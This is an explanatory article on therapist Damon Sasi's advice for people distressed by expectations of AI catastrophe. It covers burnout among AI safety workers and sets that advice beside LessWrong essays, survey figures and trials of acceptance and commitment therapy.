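# Damon Sasi on AI doom anxiety and burnout among AI safety workers

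## Who is Damon Sasi, and what distress is he responding to?

Damon Sasi is an American therapist, novelist and teacher who writes online as Daystar Eld. Part of his work concerns people who have to carry on with their lives and jobs while expecting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in catastrophe. Many of them feel doom anxiety, an informal term rather than a clinical diagnosis, for persistent fear or despair tied to the belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. AI safety workers are especially exposed to it because they deal with the subject all day at work. They include anyone whose work aims to reduce serious harm from AI, whether through research, policy, communication or support.

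Many of these people belong to two overlapping communities. The rationality community is the people and groups around the forum LessWrong who try to reason and make decisions better. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Both took an early interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, and some of their members have changed careers because of it.

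### A therapist inside the community

Sasi, whose full surname is Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, came to the rationality community through fiction. Around 2011 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. It impressed him so much that he abandoned a book he had finished and began *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, a serial he added a chapter to every month for more than a decade. Its readers call the genre rational fiction, in which characters make only mistakes that fit their motives and history. In 2017 a reader of the serial invited him to teach at a rationality summer camp, and he has taught at camps and workshops ever since. From 2023 to 2025 he ran one himself, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP). He now spends most of his working time on therapy, writing and planning new workshops.

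Sasi discusses AI and despair at greatest length in *A therapist for people who think the world might end*, a conversation of about 73 minutes filmed at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the rationality community holds many of its events. The interviewer, John, runs the YouTube channel johncgreer and posted the transcript on LessWrong some time after the recording. The conversation almost certainly dates from 2025 or later, because Sasi mentions running WARP in 2025 and having worked on the serial for over twelve years, and he had been writing it for about four years when the invitation came in 2017. Much of the conversation is about dating, video games and AI companions. AI risk, doom and burnout together take up less than ten minutes, and John, a friendly host, rarely presses Sasi for reasons. John made the transcript with AI and corrected only parts of it by hand, so the general meaning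 of an answer is more reliable than its exact wording.

Sasi thinks society is unprepared for AI's technical, political, economic and military consequences, and equally unprepared to share the world with something clearly smarter than people. He has looked into the counterarguments and finds most of the people who make them "really, really high on copium", slang for comforting self-deception. These are clever people he respects, who put perhaps 20% or 30% on AI being a serious problem and expect to work out a solution along the way. A 20% chance of disaster would frighten most people, so he mainly disagrees with them about whether working it out along the way will be good enough. He does not rebut any particular counterargument in the interview, so this is an impression from someone who has read about the subject.

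It stems from a worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. As far as Sasi can see, nobody has a plan for solving it, so he cares less than many of his peers about timelines, their estimates of how many years remain until AI becomes transformative or dangerous. Whether the answer is five years, twenty or a hundred makes little emotional difference to him, because somebody's children would need the problem solved in any case.

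Sasi says he is not a technical person, has no complete picture of how a superintelligent system would end the world, and relies partly on other people's knowledge. He suspects this is one reason the danger does not feel vivid to him. Another is his temperament, as he describes himself as unusually good at not fretting over things outside his control. He shares the belief of the people he advises but very little of their fear. That may make him a steadying presence, but it also means his own calm is weak evidence that his methods would calm anyone else.

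### How despair became a public subject

Yudkowsky, whose novel drew Sasi in, also wrote the community's best-known statement of hopelessness. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research organisation he had co-founded, was adopting a strategy of "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was now so slim that people would do better to work for dignity instead of victory.

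Yudkowsky used "dignity" in a technical sense, measured by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand counts almost exactly as much as raising it from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, because each roughly doubles the odds and so adds about one unit to the base-two logarithm. Someone who measures progress this way can do worthwhile work without expecting humanity to survive. Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes, because people who break ordinary ethical rules for a little extra hope tend to misjudge even whether they are helping or doing harm.

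Because of its date, the post could be read as an April Fools' joke, but many readers replied seriously. One asked what ordinary forum members could do to help with the new strategy. Another proposed guidance on mental health, said the post had moved him to tears, and guessed, without data, that such thoughts hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly". A climate activist from the group Scientist Rebellion wrote that paralysing depression among members had also threatened her movement's cause. She said the movement had set up trainings and task forces against burnout, and had learned that people could keep acting without optimism.

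Other replies supported Yudkowsky's warning. One commenter wanted to reconsider gambles that people had earlier rejected as too risky, and suggested raising a researcher's output by letting another researcher control an electrode in their pleasure centre. Yudkowsky told him to "exhale, step back" and leave alone the reputations of people doing patient work. Despair had become a practical concern for the forum as well as a private one, because it could make people reckless as easily as it could paralyse them.

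Four years later the subject reached a far larger public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reported that views of Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Sasi took his belief that no plan exists from others, and Hubinger's statement gives it a specialist's support.

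Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the reach, since more senior people had made it before. He points to a public that had already turned against data centres, with 64% of respondents in one poll opposed to building them rapidly. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views aren't evidence either way about whether Coxon is right. But they made the subject much harder for a person prone to doom anxiety to avoid in September than in February.

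Coxon's warning was about the companies' conduct, and resigning in protest is not a sign of mental illness. But two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported signs of strain among staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' most advanced models. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) relayed the story in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (the headline opens with "Are we making a monster?"). Several of the institute's employees had taken leave for their mental health or gone to professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter said staff were under pressure from intense rounds of testing before each new model's release and from seeing the technology spread and improve faster than they had expected.

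"Several" doesn't tell us how common leave is, and any sizeable employer will have some people on leave. The two pressures are still worth distinguishing, because dismay at the test results is specific to the AI industry, while heavy testing before a deadline would tire people in any industry.

### How common is it?

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, has tried to measure the problem. His team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the EA movement. He presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The host, Rodriguez (2026), recorded the episode on 12 and 15 June. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, as some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in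 their field for less than ten years.

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent selected six difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Far fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), interpersonal difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). About 52% said their difficulties did at least moderate damage to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

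These figures are rough. With 80 respondents, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, assuming a random sample. The figures could be too high because people who find the work painful have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, or too low because people who quit over that pain are missing from a sample of those still working. The sample also mixes AI safety workers with people who work on factory farming and may not fear AI at all.

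Hopelessness and fear of death, the difficulties closest to doom anxiety, are near the bottom of the list, while those at the top could come from any demanding office job. But the list doesn't show why someone who ticked "difficulty switching off" can't switch off. Rodriguez had also spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They said some patients feel a kind of high when they first take up these ideas, and later slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, in which they compulsively watch news sites and social media and feel they can't slow down while the crisis continues.

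*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, sketches two such people. Bella has learned that nobody knows for sure how to align a highly capable AI. She cannot tell whether she has one year left or five, and she feels worse after a psychotherapist treats her fear as irrational. Chang works in an AI laboratory on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. AI safety has taken over the rest of his life too, and he even has a tattoo of a paperclip, the community's symbol for an AI that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. Either of them might report trouble switching off, but so might overworked people in other professions.

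That ambiguity is central to a dispute that followed on the EA Forum, where one reader compared Greenberg's results with figures for early-career academics that GPT had found. The academic figures came from two surveys by the journal *Nature*, of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, a meta-analysis covering 15,626 PhD students, and studies of 302 PhD students in Australia and 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin.

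| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of the Australian students had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% of students in the meta-analysis had clinically significant symptoms |
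| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% of postdocs reported symptoms of a depressive disorder; 24% of students in the meta-analysis had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of the Berlin researchers were severely lonely or worse, during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% (or of cutting back) | 51% of postdocs, over work-related mental health |

The reader concluded that AI safety workers flatter themselves by thinking they suffer because they carry the fate of the world, when long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain most of their distress. If so, the field could borrow remedies that universities have already tried. Another participant objected that academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. Similar rates of distress without those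 pressures would suggest that something particular to the work is causing it.

The objection depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and many are not. A reply cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time posts at AI safety organisations in 2025, compared with a projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the larger fellowships, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4% to 7%. When MATS followed up 18 fellows five months after they finished an extended stay, a third were doing independent research and about 17% were unemployed. The sample is very small, but the pattern looks much like life after a PhD.

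Rates like Greenberg's are ordinary among ambitious young people in insecure intellectual work, so they cannot by themselves show that thinking about extinction does special harm. They also cannot show that it does none, because two groups can have the same percentage for different reasons. The rows of the table also measure somewhat different things. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is a much lower bar than showing symptoms of a disorder, and the academics may well be worse off on the clinical measures, given how few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a disorder. A better test would compare AI safety workers with similar contracts and hours but different expectations of catastrophe, or follow the same people as their expectations change.

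What helps depends on the cause of the distress. A three-year contract would help a researcher who dreads the next grant application, but it would do little for Bella, who is afraid of what AI will do and whose therapist could not take that fear seriously.

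## How does he advise people to live with the expectation of catastrophe?

When the interviewer asks Sasi what he tells people who are suffering because they expect doom, he responds by asking whether the expectation is causing the distress or "just feeding into something that's already there." He thinks both happen. The rest of his advice is about control and grief, and he relies on two essays published on LessWrong on the same day in February 2023.

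### Is fear of AI the cause?

Sasi gives no method in the interview for telling the two cases apart. Ruby, a LessWrong writer, offers a rough one in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). Someone who can think of nothing but doom, or is always anxious about it, probably has a separate mental health problem too, even if the situation justifies some of the fear. Ruby recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people face what frightens them without the rituals they use for relief. Here they would face painful feelings about doom and whatever provokes them. An obvious ritual to give up is compulsive news-checking. Ruby also warns that expecting doom can depress people and that depressed people make gloomier predictions, so a very high estimate of the risk may partly be a symptom of depression.

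Valentine, another LessWrong writer, goes much further in a post called *Here's the exit*. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a compilation of coping advice, summarises his claim that most discussion of alignment on the forum is a way of burying bodily and emotional pain under intense thought. He tells people to "land on earth and get sober". He thinks they are living in a hallucination if their bodies are in emergency mode when their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes.

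Some readers recognised themselves in this. Others replied that their inner lives were nothing like it and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One reader thought that two people they knew who panicked about the environment had ordinary anxiety, and that blaming the planet spared them from wondering whether to see a doctor. That may well be true of those two, but Valentine's test would also dismiss reasonable fears. A patient waiting for biopsy results can't do anything useful in the next few minutes either, and nobody would call that fear a hallucination.

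Sasi's version is more modest and easier to defend. The answer to his question matters for treatment but not for judging how dangerous AI is, because a person can be right about the danger and also have an anxiety disorder. A therapist who assumes that the belief is the illness will fail someone like Bella, and one who discusses only AI may miss a depression that began years earlier.

He also thinks the rationality and EA communities contain so many distressed people because they attract people who take ideas seriously and feel a strong duty to do good, then give them especially frightening problems to think about. He suspects that without these communities, many of them would be worrying about climate change instead. He once met a young person who wanted to go into mathematics but considered pure maths a pointless degree when the world was at stake. The student felt he ought to be handing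 out climate pamphlets in the street, which he didn't want to do and wasn't good at, and he was miserable about it.

One student's case can illustrate the theory, but confirming it would require evidence that people were already unusually conscientious or anxious before they heard about AI risk. Even if they were, taking up AI risk as a cause could still have made things worse. An unusually conscientious person will probably worry about something, but worrying about human extinction may be a good deal harder on them than worrying about a local food bank.

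### What can a person control?

Sasi next advises people to notice what they can and can't control. Gretta Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), one of the essays he recommends, gives the fullest account of how to do this. Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sexual problems, starts from the Serenity Prayer used in Alcoholics Anonymous. She prescribes agency for what a person can control and acceptance for what they can't. She considers large catastrophes mostly beyond a person's control, since even a leading AI researcher won't save everyone alone. She writes that people who try to control such things anyway give themselves anxiety disorders, and that others become furious or depressed.

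Duleba uses "acceptance" to mean seeing clearly what is happening and how small one's own part in it is. It doesn't require approving of the situation or giving up. She wants people to keep striving toward achievable goals that stretch them a little, and she explicitly gives them permission to work on things unrelated to the catastrophe. She also advises mixing work and play evenly from now on, because putting off rewards for decades of work makes less sense when those decades are in doubt.

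AI risk as a whole doesn't fit in either bucket, because most people's influence on it is tiny but not zero, and a few people's may be considerable. The sorting works better on particular actions. A researcher can't control whether humanity survives, but can apply for a job, finish a paper or write to a legislator.

It is also convenient to believe "I can't control that," so Sasi tries to make sure he isn't tricking himself into thinking there is nothing he can do. Every few years he sets aside his current plans and asks from first principles what else he should be doing for the world, for himself or for other people. He says the habit has led to several major changes in his life that turned out well. Much of its value probably comes from the long interval, which leaves room for changes as large as a new career without the lost sleep that asking every night would bring.

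### Making success depend on effort

The other essay Sasi recommends is Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023). Sabien, a former schoolteacher, tells his pupils not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. If a child can feel settled only once their parents admit they were unfair, the parents control whether the child ever feels settled. The child can choose a different condition, but Sabien says many people have never realised they have this choice.

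He applies this to extinction using a psychological model he calls somewhat obscure, in which people feel all right only while they have a plan and expect it to succeed. When the plan fails, they grow depressed, search frantically for another, or deceive themselves. A plan that requires being alive in thirty years is fragile for anyone who expects AI to kill them sooner. So Sabien aims to have done the best he could, given what he had and where he was. Everyone's death would still be a huge tragedy, but he believes it "can't quite cut at the core" of a person who has met that standard.

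He uses "best" to mean the best a person can realistically do. People often torment themselves over what he calls fabricated options, things they imagine they could have done but couldn't. Someone at the limit of their strength who thinks they should have worked harder is comparing themselves with a person who didn't exist. Yudkowsky's "dignity" also lets people succeed in a world they expect to lose, but they earn it by improving the odds of survival, whereas someone can meet Sabien's standard even if all their efforts fail.

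Logan Strohl, Sabien's spouse, objected in the comments on *A Way To Be Okay* that this sounded self-deceptive. Strohl suggested that changing one's victory condition might be the same trick as in a story adapted from Kierkegaard, where a man who cannot marry the princess he loves decides that a rich brewer's widow would be just as good. Sabien replied that he hated that response too and wanted to go on valuing things he couldn't have. Later he wrote "I think I'm actually just wrong here", and said people should be ready to become what Kierkegaard calls knights of infinite resignation, who keep loving the princess while accepting that they will never have her. He added that his own deepest values stay fixed while he looks for new ways to act on them.

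The concession improves the advice because it lets Sabien judge himself by his effort and the world by what happens to it, and only the second judgement has to be bleak. The conscientious people Sasi describes may still struggle to apply it, because they can't stop asking "did I do my best?" Sabien's warning about fabricated options is meant to stop them, but they have to decide for themselves which options were fabricated, and guilt will push them towards thinking that more was possible. Another commenter doubted that everyone can change how much control they feel they have.

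### Grieving for a future

Sasi says grief is also for things that might happen, and that he went through it himself. He faced the possibility that he would not finish work he cares about, which he noticed had existed before anyone worried about AI. He found the thought of the whole world ending definitely worse. Mourning an expected loss that hasn't happened is called anticipatory grief, and Sasi doesn't describe how to grieve this way.

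Duleba does. Most guides to grief concern someone who has died, she points out, and rely on memories and gratitude, which are little use for a future that never arrived. Her own method has six steps:

1. Picture in detail the future you had expected, and what about it gave you joy and hope.
2. Acknowledge that it was never really yours, because it was only a prediction.
3. Picture the world you now believe in and look for the differences. Most will be bad, though a few may be a relief.
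4. Let the anger, fear, sadness and despair build up and then subside.
5. Look after your body by stretching, drinking water or resting.
6. Get up and get on with your life.

When the fourth step is most intense, she wonders whether she can bear it, and so far she always has. She repeats the exercise because nobody can feel all of a large loss in one sitting. She thinks the alternative is to go numb, and that people who stay numb too long end up sleepwalking through their lives.

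Readers' experience suggests that grieving takes much longer than a list of steps implies. Raemon wrote in reply to *A Way To Be Okay* that he had grieved intensively for a few months and then on and off, and realised two years later that he still wasn't finished. Company had helped him most, at two solstice gatherings in the woods with about ten people each and in a long talk with one other person. Another reader needed about three years, but got through the first half in a month or two after starting to grieve deliberately. Neither could know how they would have felt if they had just waited.

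Two of Duleba's commenters disagreed with her in opposite ways. One thought her thesis was partly right, but he was still not okay. He envied his wife, who as far as he knew had no idea that anyone held these beliefs, and he resented AI researchers and LessWrong. He was thinking of leaving the forum for good and suggested that readers who weren't going to solve alignment do the same. Duleba told him to do whatever he needed to look after himself. She guessed that he was keeping quiet to protect his wife, and hoped he could find someone to talk to who already knew about the danger and was further along in accepting it.

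The other commenter denied that acceptance needs grief. He described acceptance as a single move, in which "you say all's well and you move on". He allowed that it takes a lot of preparation, and he warned against becoming so accepting that one stops acting. But he was not convinced that AI would cause a disaster, so he had never tried his method on the belief that was troubling the others. Under Sabien's essay, he admitted that he would probably find acceptance harder if he thought humanity's fall was inevitable.

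### Does calm transfer?

Sasi, who is calm by temperament, has a similar problem. He does think neurotic people can change to some degree by training their nervous systems to cut rumination short and move on to action, although he warns that meditation makes some of them worse. He has seen stressed, awkward people relax after learning a form of the Alexander Technique that trains awareness of one's surroundings. Duleba's testimony is more useful to an anxious reader than his, because she feels the fear sharply. When she thinks of her three children's lives being cut short, she can barely breathe.

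Sasi also cites EA's best-known leaders as evidence. They are "not wearing ash and sackcloth", he says. Most have children or want them, and they lead more or less normal, happy lives, even if some give away a lot of money or chose their profession because of their beliefs. He concludes that they have some extra understanding or emotional skill that lets them live well with the same ideas that crush other people.

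The leaders show that a person can take these ideas seriously and still have a good life, but they can't show that skill is the reason. Anyone who broke down in their second year is unlikely to be running an organisation in their tenth. The leaders may also have been calmer to begin with, and they tend to have more money, status and influence than a junior researcher on a short contract. Sasi is also judging from outside, where private distress is hard to see.

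### Yudkowsky's refusal

People, often journalists, have asked Yudkowsky for years how he copes, and his answer doesn't include a grieving exercise. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) describes three of his habits. One is that, as a novelist, he considers the person who goes mad as the world ends a cliché he would never write, so he declines to become one. Another is that he refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. Someone once confessed to him in anguish that they had nearly destroyed the world by building AI. They had come nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky was exasperated because they had found a new way to be the main character.

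His third habit is to decide to stay sane, which he explains with the example of getting out of bed. Sometimes he notices that he is picturing himself lying there, so he pictures himself getting up instead and lets his body follow. He thinks the image works as an instruction, though it feels like a prediction. In the same way, a person who keeps telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in their position may be instructing themselves to fall apart. He therefore refuses to rehearse any particular breakdown. He insists that this is different from believing something false because it is useful.

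Yudkowsky and Duleba disagree less about pain than this suggests. He compares some suffering to the pain of a hand on a hot stove, which no change of script will remove, and he recommends medication where it fixes a chemical problem. He objects to the behaviour people add on top of the pain. Duleba wants people to set grief aside and get on with their lives. They mainly disagree about how much attention to pay to feelings. She wants people to go looking for the feeling, while he considers his own feelings much less interesting than the world ending.

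Yudkowsky predicted that his methods would help almost nobody, but Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the post, said it had helped him realise that he could choose to be less melodramatic. Kaj Sotala objected that acting crazy was the lesser problem. The greater one was that people whose sense of meaning depends on having a lasting effect on the world may not know what a sane response is when the world is going to end. One reply offered "Stay still, die quietly" as a minimum plan, to be replaced by anything better. This rules out panic but gives the people Sotala described nothing to live for. Duleba's goals and Sabien's standard of effort are at least attempts to give them something.

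Another reader slept badly while he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, before bed. He didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did, and when he stopped reading it he slept well again. He had been anxious without dramatizing it, and deciding to be sane wouldn't have helped him before he noticed the cause. Yudkowsky's approach seems best suited to people who already catch themselves performing despair, and Duleba's to people who have gone numb. Scammell and DivineMango likewise warn that what is great for one person may be bad for another.

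### What have trials of acceptance found?

Psychologists have tested acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a formal treatment that resembles this advice and combines acceptance of painful feelings with mindfulness and changes in behaviour. Ruby, who adapted ACT for AI doom, stresses that it means accepting the emotion as bearable while still trying to change the reality. Terminal illness is a fair test of this approach because the patients' fear is justified and a therapist can't argue them out of it.

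*Acceptance and Commitment Therapy plus usual care for improving quality of life* (Gould, McDermott, Thompson et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in people with motor neuron disease, which is progressive, fatal and incurable. The team recruited adults at 16 British clinics. All of them received usual care, and half also received up to eight one-hour sessions of the therapy, which the team had revised after interviewing 14 patients and 11 therapists. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had received the therapy, according to *Acceptance and commitment therapy for people living with motor neuron disease*.

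The main outcome was quality of life after six months. National Elf Service's *ACT now for MND* reports that patients who had ACT scored higher than those who hadn't, with *d* = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.77), where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient who had ACT was doing better than about 68% of those who hadn't. After nine months *d* was 0.53. This moderate benefit lasted while the disease advanced, so it is the best evidence here that people can live better with a terrible expectation that is true.

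However, the comparison group had no extra sessions of any kind, so some of the benefit may have come from spending eight hours with an attentive professional. Other research doesn't settle how much. *Efficacy of Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* (2022) pooled 12 trials with 890 participants and found a small reduction in distress, of 0.31 standard deviations. Only two of those trials, with 120 participants in total, compared ACT with another active programme. Their combined estimate was 0.12, with an interval from −1.92 to 2.16, which is too wide to show whether ACT worked better or worse than the alternatives. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covered 16 trials in distressed cancer patients, but these had only 711 participants in total, an average of about 44 each.

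Illness also differs from AI risk in that a dying patient can accept the facts without harming anyone, whereas AI safety workers who made peace with extinction might stop trying to prevent it. Climate distress is closer to AI doom anxiety in this respect. In a pilot randomised trial, people distressed by climate change who received individually tailored cognitive behavioural therapy online improved more than those on a waiting list on depression (*d* = 0.87), stress (0.76), quality of life (0.79) and climate distress (0.79). They did not become measurably less active on behalf of the environment, though a pilot could easily miss a modest drop. Comparisons with a waiting list also tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefits. The therapy did not significantly reduce anxiety, the symptom that people with doom anxiety would most want it to relieve.

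A newer programme pairs acceptance and agency much as Duleba does. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (2025) describes a planned trial with 50 people aged 14 to 25 who are distressed about climate change. Half will get three sessions with a professional and six weeks of a smartphone programme that combines managing emotions with meaningful action. A trial this small can show whether young people will use the programme, but it will give only early signs of whether it works.

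## Why does he think people who try to prevent catastrophe burn out?

Someone who has come to terms with the possibility of catastrophe can still burn out trying to prevent it. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness that grow out of work or a sense of duty, and more than half of the people in Greenberg's survey reported it. Sasi thinks most people who burn out do so because they are responsible for more than they have the power to change, though he accepts that overwork plays a part.

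### Responsibility without power

Sasi thinks burnout begins when someone feels responsible for an outcome, either because a boss expects it of them or because they expect it of themselves. The more responsible they feel, the more power they need over the outcome for their efforts to seem worthwhile. Without that power, they work hard, see little change and start to feel that the work is pointless. Eventually they lose their motivation and become depressed and hopeless. Many also blame themselves and think a better person would have succeeded.

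Sasi sees this pattern in medicine and crisis work, but also in ordinary office jobs and relationships. He points out that most people work for institutions whose values differ somewhat from their own. In his experience, those who avoid burnout either pay little attention to the larger issues or feel they are still making a meaningful difference. AI safety workers can hardly ignore the larger issues, so they depend on feeling that they make a difference.

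An invented example shows how hard that can be. Suppose all AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%, and 2,000 people contribute equally. Each person lowers the risk by 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.001 of a percentage point. If one of them, Dana, had never joined the field, the risk would be 18.001% instead of 18%. Even if she did a hundred times as much good as the average worker, she would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

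If Dana feels responsible for the survival of humanity, she will never feel that she has done her job, however much she works, and she will never find out whether her 0.001 mattered. Her colleague Emil contributes exactly as much, but he feels responsible for finishing an evaluation of a new AI model by the end of the month. He has the model, the test questions and enough time, so success is largely up to him, and he will know when he has succeeded.

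The same arithmetic explains why Dana can't easily think like Emil. A thousandth of a percentage point is one chance in 100,000, or an average of 80,000 lives among 8 billion people. Anyone who takes that number seriously will struggle to justify a weekend off, even though their effect on the overall risk is too small to notice. Emil is vulnerable too. If his employer releases the model regardless of what he finds, he will have responsibility without power, of the kind found in ordinary office jobs.

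Holly Elmore, who campaigns against building superintelligence, knows Dana's state of mind from experience. She writes in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility* that she often feels as if saving the world were her job and she could do it if she held on tighter. She gets angry with herself for failing to convince more people. She now considers this feeling "a delusion of omnipotence", though it resembles compassion and duty. When she remembers that the threat isn't her fault, she usually cries, because everyone could die even if she does her best. A few minutes later it seems obvious that she never controlled everyone's fate, and she can carry on calmly.

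Elmore has no more power after these episodes than before. She has only stopped demanding the impossible of herself, and her relief is what we would expect from Sasi's account. But she says she often forgets the lesson, and although she describes strain and self-reproach, she never says she burned out.

### Strohl's explanation, and an exchange with Sasi

Logan Strohl, who objected to Sabien's essay, has a different explanation. Strohl (2023) argues in *My Model Of EA Burnout* that people in EA usually burn out after years of serving values they think they should have while neglecting the ones they do have. Values here are the drives that get a person to act, such as to choose a hike over a film.

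Strohl imagines someone with eleven such values, among them novelty, beauty, comfort, excitement and the wellbeing of others. This person learns that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI might kill everyone, and is more frightened than ever before. They reason that none of their values can survive if humanity doesn't, so they need a new strategy. Influenced by new friends who think the same way, they adopt a list of seven values that includes impact, calibration and collaboration. Only the wellbeing of others and personal longevity remain from the original eleven.

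Over a couple of years they change their career, friends and hobbies to match. They give up designing computer games, which offered novelty and beauty but wouldn't save the world. The new list describes a sensible strategy, but most of it doesn't motivate them, and little in their life now satisfies the values that do. Gradually they become unable to act at all, even in their free time, and they panic when they think about work. Strohl has been through severe burnout and says recovery takes several years, perhaps ten. The advice is to build a life in which one's real self can thrive and give the surplus to the cause.

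Sasi, commenting as DaystarEld, thought this was broadly correct but said it largely depended on a second factor, the mismatch between responsibility and power. Strohl then added a note to the post saying the model was incomplete. Strohl was almost certain that responsibility had something to do with burnout, but remained uneasy with Sasi's version and suspected it wasn't a "gears-level model", the forum's term for an explanation of how each part affects the next. Strohl also admitted to feeling defensive, because such an account might lose something good about taking responsibility.

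Sasi says that powerlessness makes effort feel pointless and that people then lose motivation, but he doesn't explain why some people keep going for decades without visible results. *You're not burning out because you're tired*, a 2026 EA Forum post, offers a possible explanation. Its author, who had burned out badly a few years earlier and wrote the post with the AI model Claude, takes it from the rationality teacher Anna Salamon, who treats willpower as a currency. In her account, the planning part of the mind earns trust from deeper, more instinctive processes by choosing actions that nourish them, and the trust runs out if the planning part keeps spending it without earning more. Someone whose only goal is to save the world has promised those processes a reward that may never come, while someone who also enjoys the work or regularly finishes things keeps earning their trust.

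This mechanism fits both Strohl's explanation and Sasi's, because a person can run out of trust by failing at something they care about or by succeeding at something they don't. But the two explanations differ on who is at risk. An influential policy adviser who would much rather be designing games is at risk according to Strohl, but has the power that Sasi thinks protects people. A campaigner who cares most about stopping superintelligence but makes no progress is at risk according to Sasi and fairly safe according to Strohl. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about whether such advisers or such campaigners burn out more often.

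Other readers wondered whether EA burnout needed its own explanation. One had noticed no difference between burnout in EA and in other white-collar jobs. Another had discussed it with EA members about twenty times in five years, mostly with people well established in the movement. None had said it wasn't a problem, many had lost at least a year of their lives to it, and everyone else knew somebody who had. He thought this was worse than in the general population, but people are more likely to have that conversation if burnout has affected them. The sceptics' objection is less of a problem for Sasi's account than for Strohl's, because Sasi never claimed that burnout was specific to EA.

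### What does research on work show?

Sasi thinks a heavy burden does the most harm to people who have little power. Psychologists have studied power at work for decades, usually under the name of job control. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), Robert Karasek proposed that strain is highest in jobs that demand a lot but give workers little say in how to do them. He expected people to learn and stay motivated when demands and control were both high.

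But Karasek was writing about control over one's own tasks, while Sasi is often writing about power over what happens in the world. An independent alignment researcher who chooses every project and sets their own hours has a good job by Karasek's measure, even if they have almost no influence on whether humanity survives. Findings on job control therefore support Sasi's claims about employees with unreasonable bosses, but they are much weaker evidence about people who feel responsible for humanity's survival.

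Christina Maslach and Michael Leiter trace burnout to six kinds of mismatch between a person and a job: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. *Job Burnout*, their 2001 review with Wilmar Schaufeli, describes the control mismatch in terms very close to Sasi's. It includes having more responsibility than authority, and it distresses people who are deeply committed to results they cannot deliver. Strohl's explanation corresponds to the values mismatch. On this view, Sasi and Strohl have each identified one of six causes, and a person may suffer from several at once.

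People in AI safety give similarly mixed accounts. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant said the people they thought of as burning out had faced heavy pressure with little power, management or resources, or had relied on a promise of support and community that wasn't kept. Another had heard people excuse bad working conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency.

In *Burnout Looks Different Across the Org Chart. Watch for These Signs*, Auger-Domínguez (2026) links burnout among mid-career managers to responsibility without authority, and among early-career employees to overload that nobody notices because expectations are unclear. Her article is advice for leaders, not a study, but if she is right, Sasi's diagnosis may fit a team leader better than a new research fellow who doesn't know how much work is enough.

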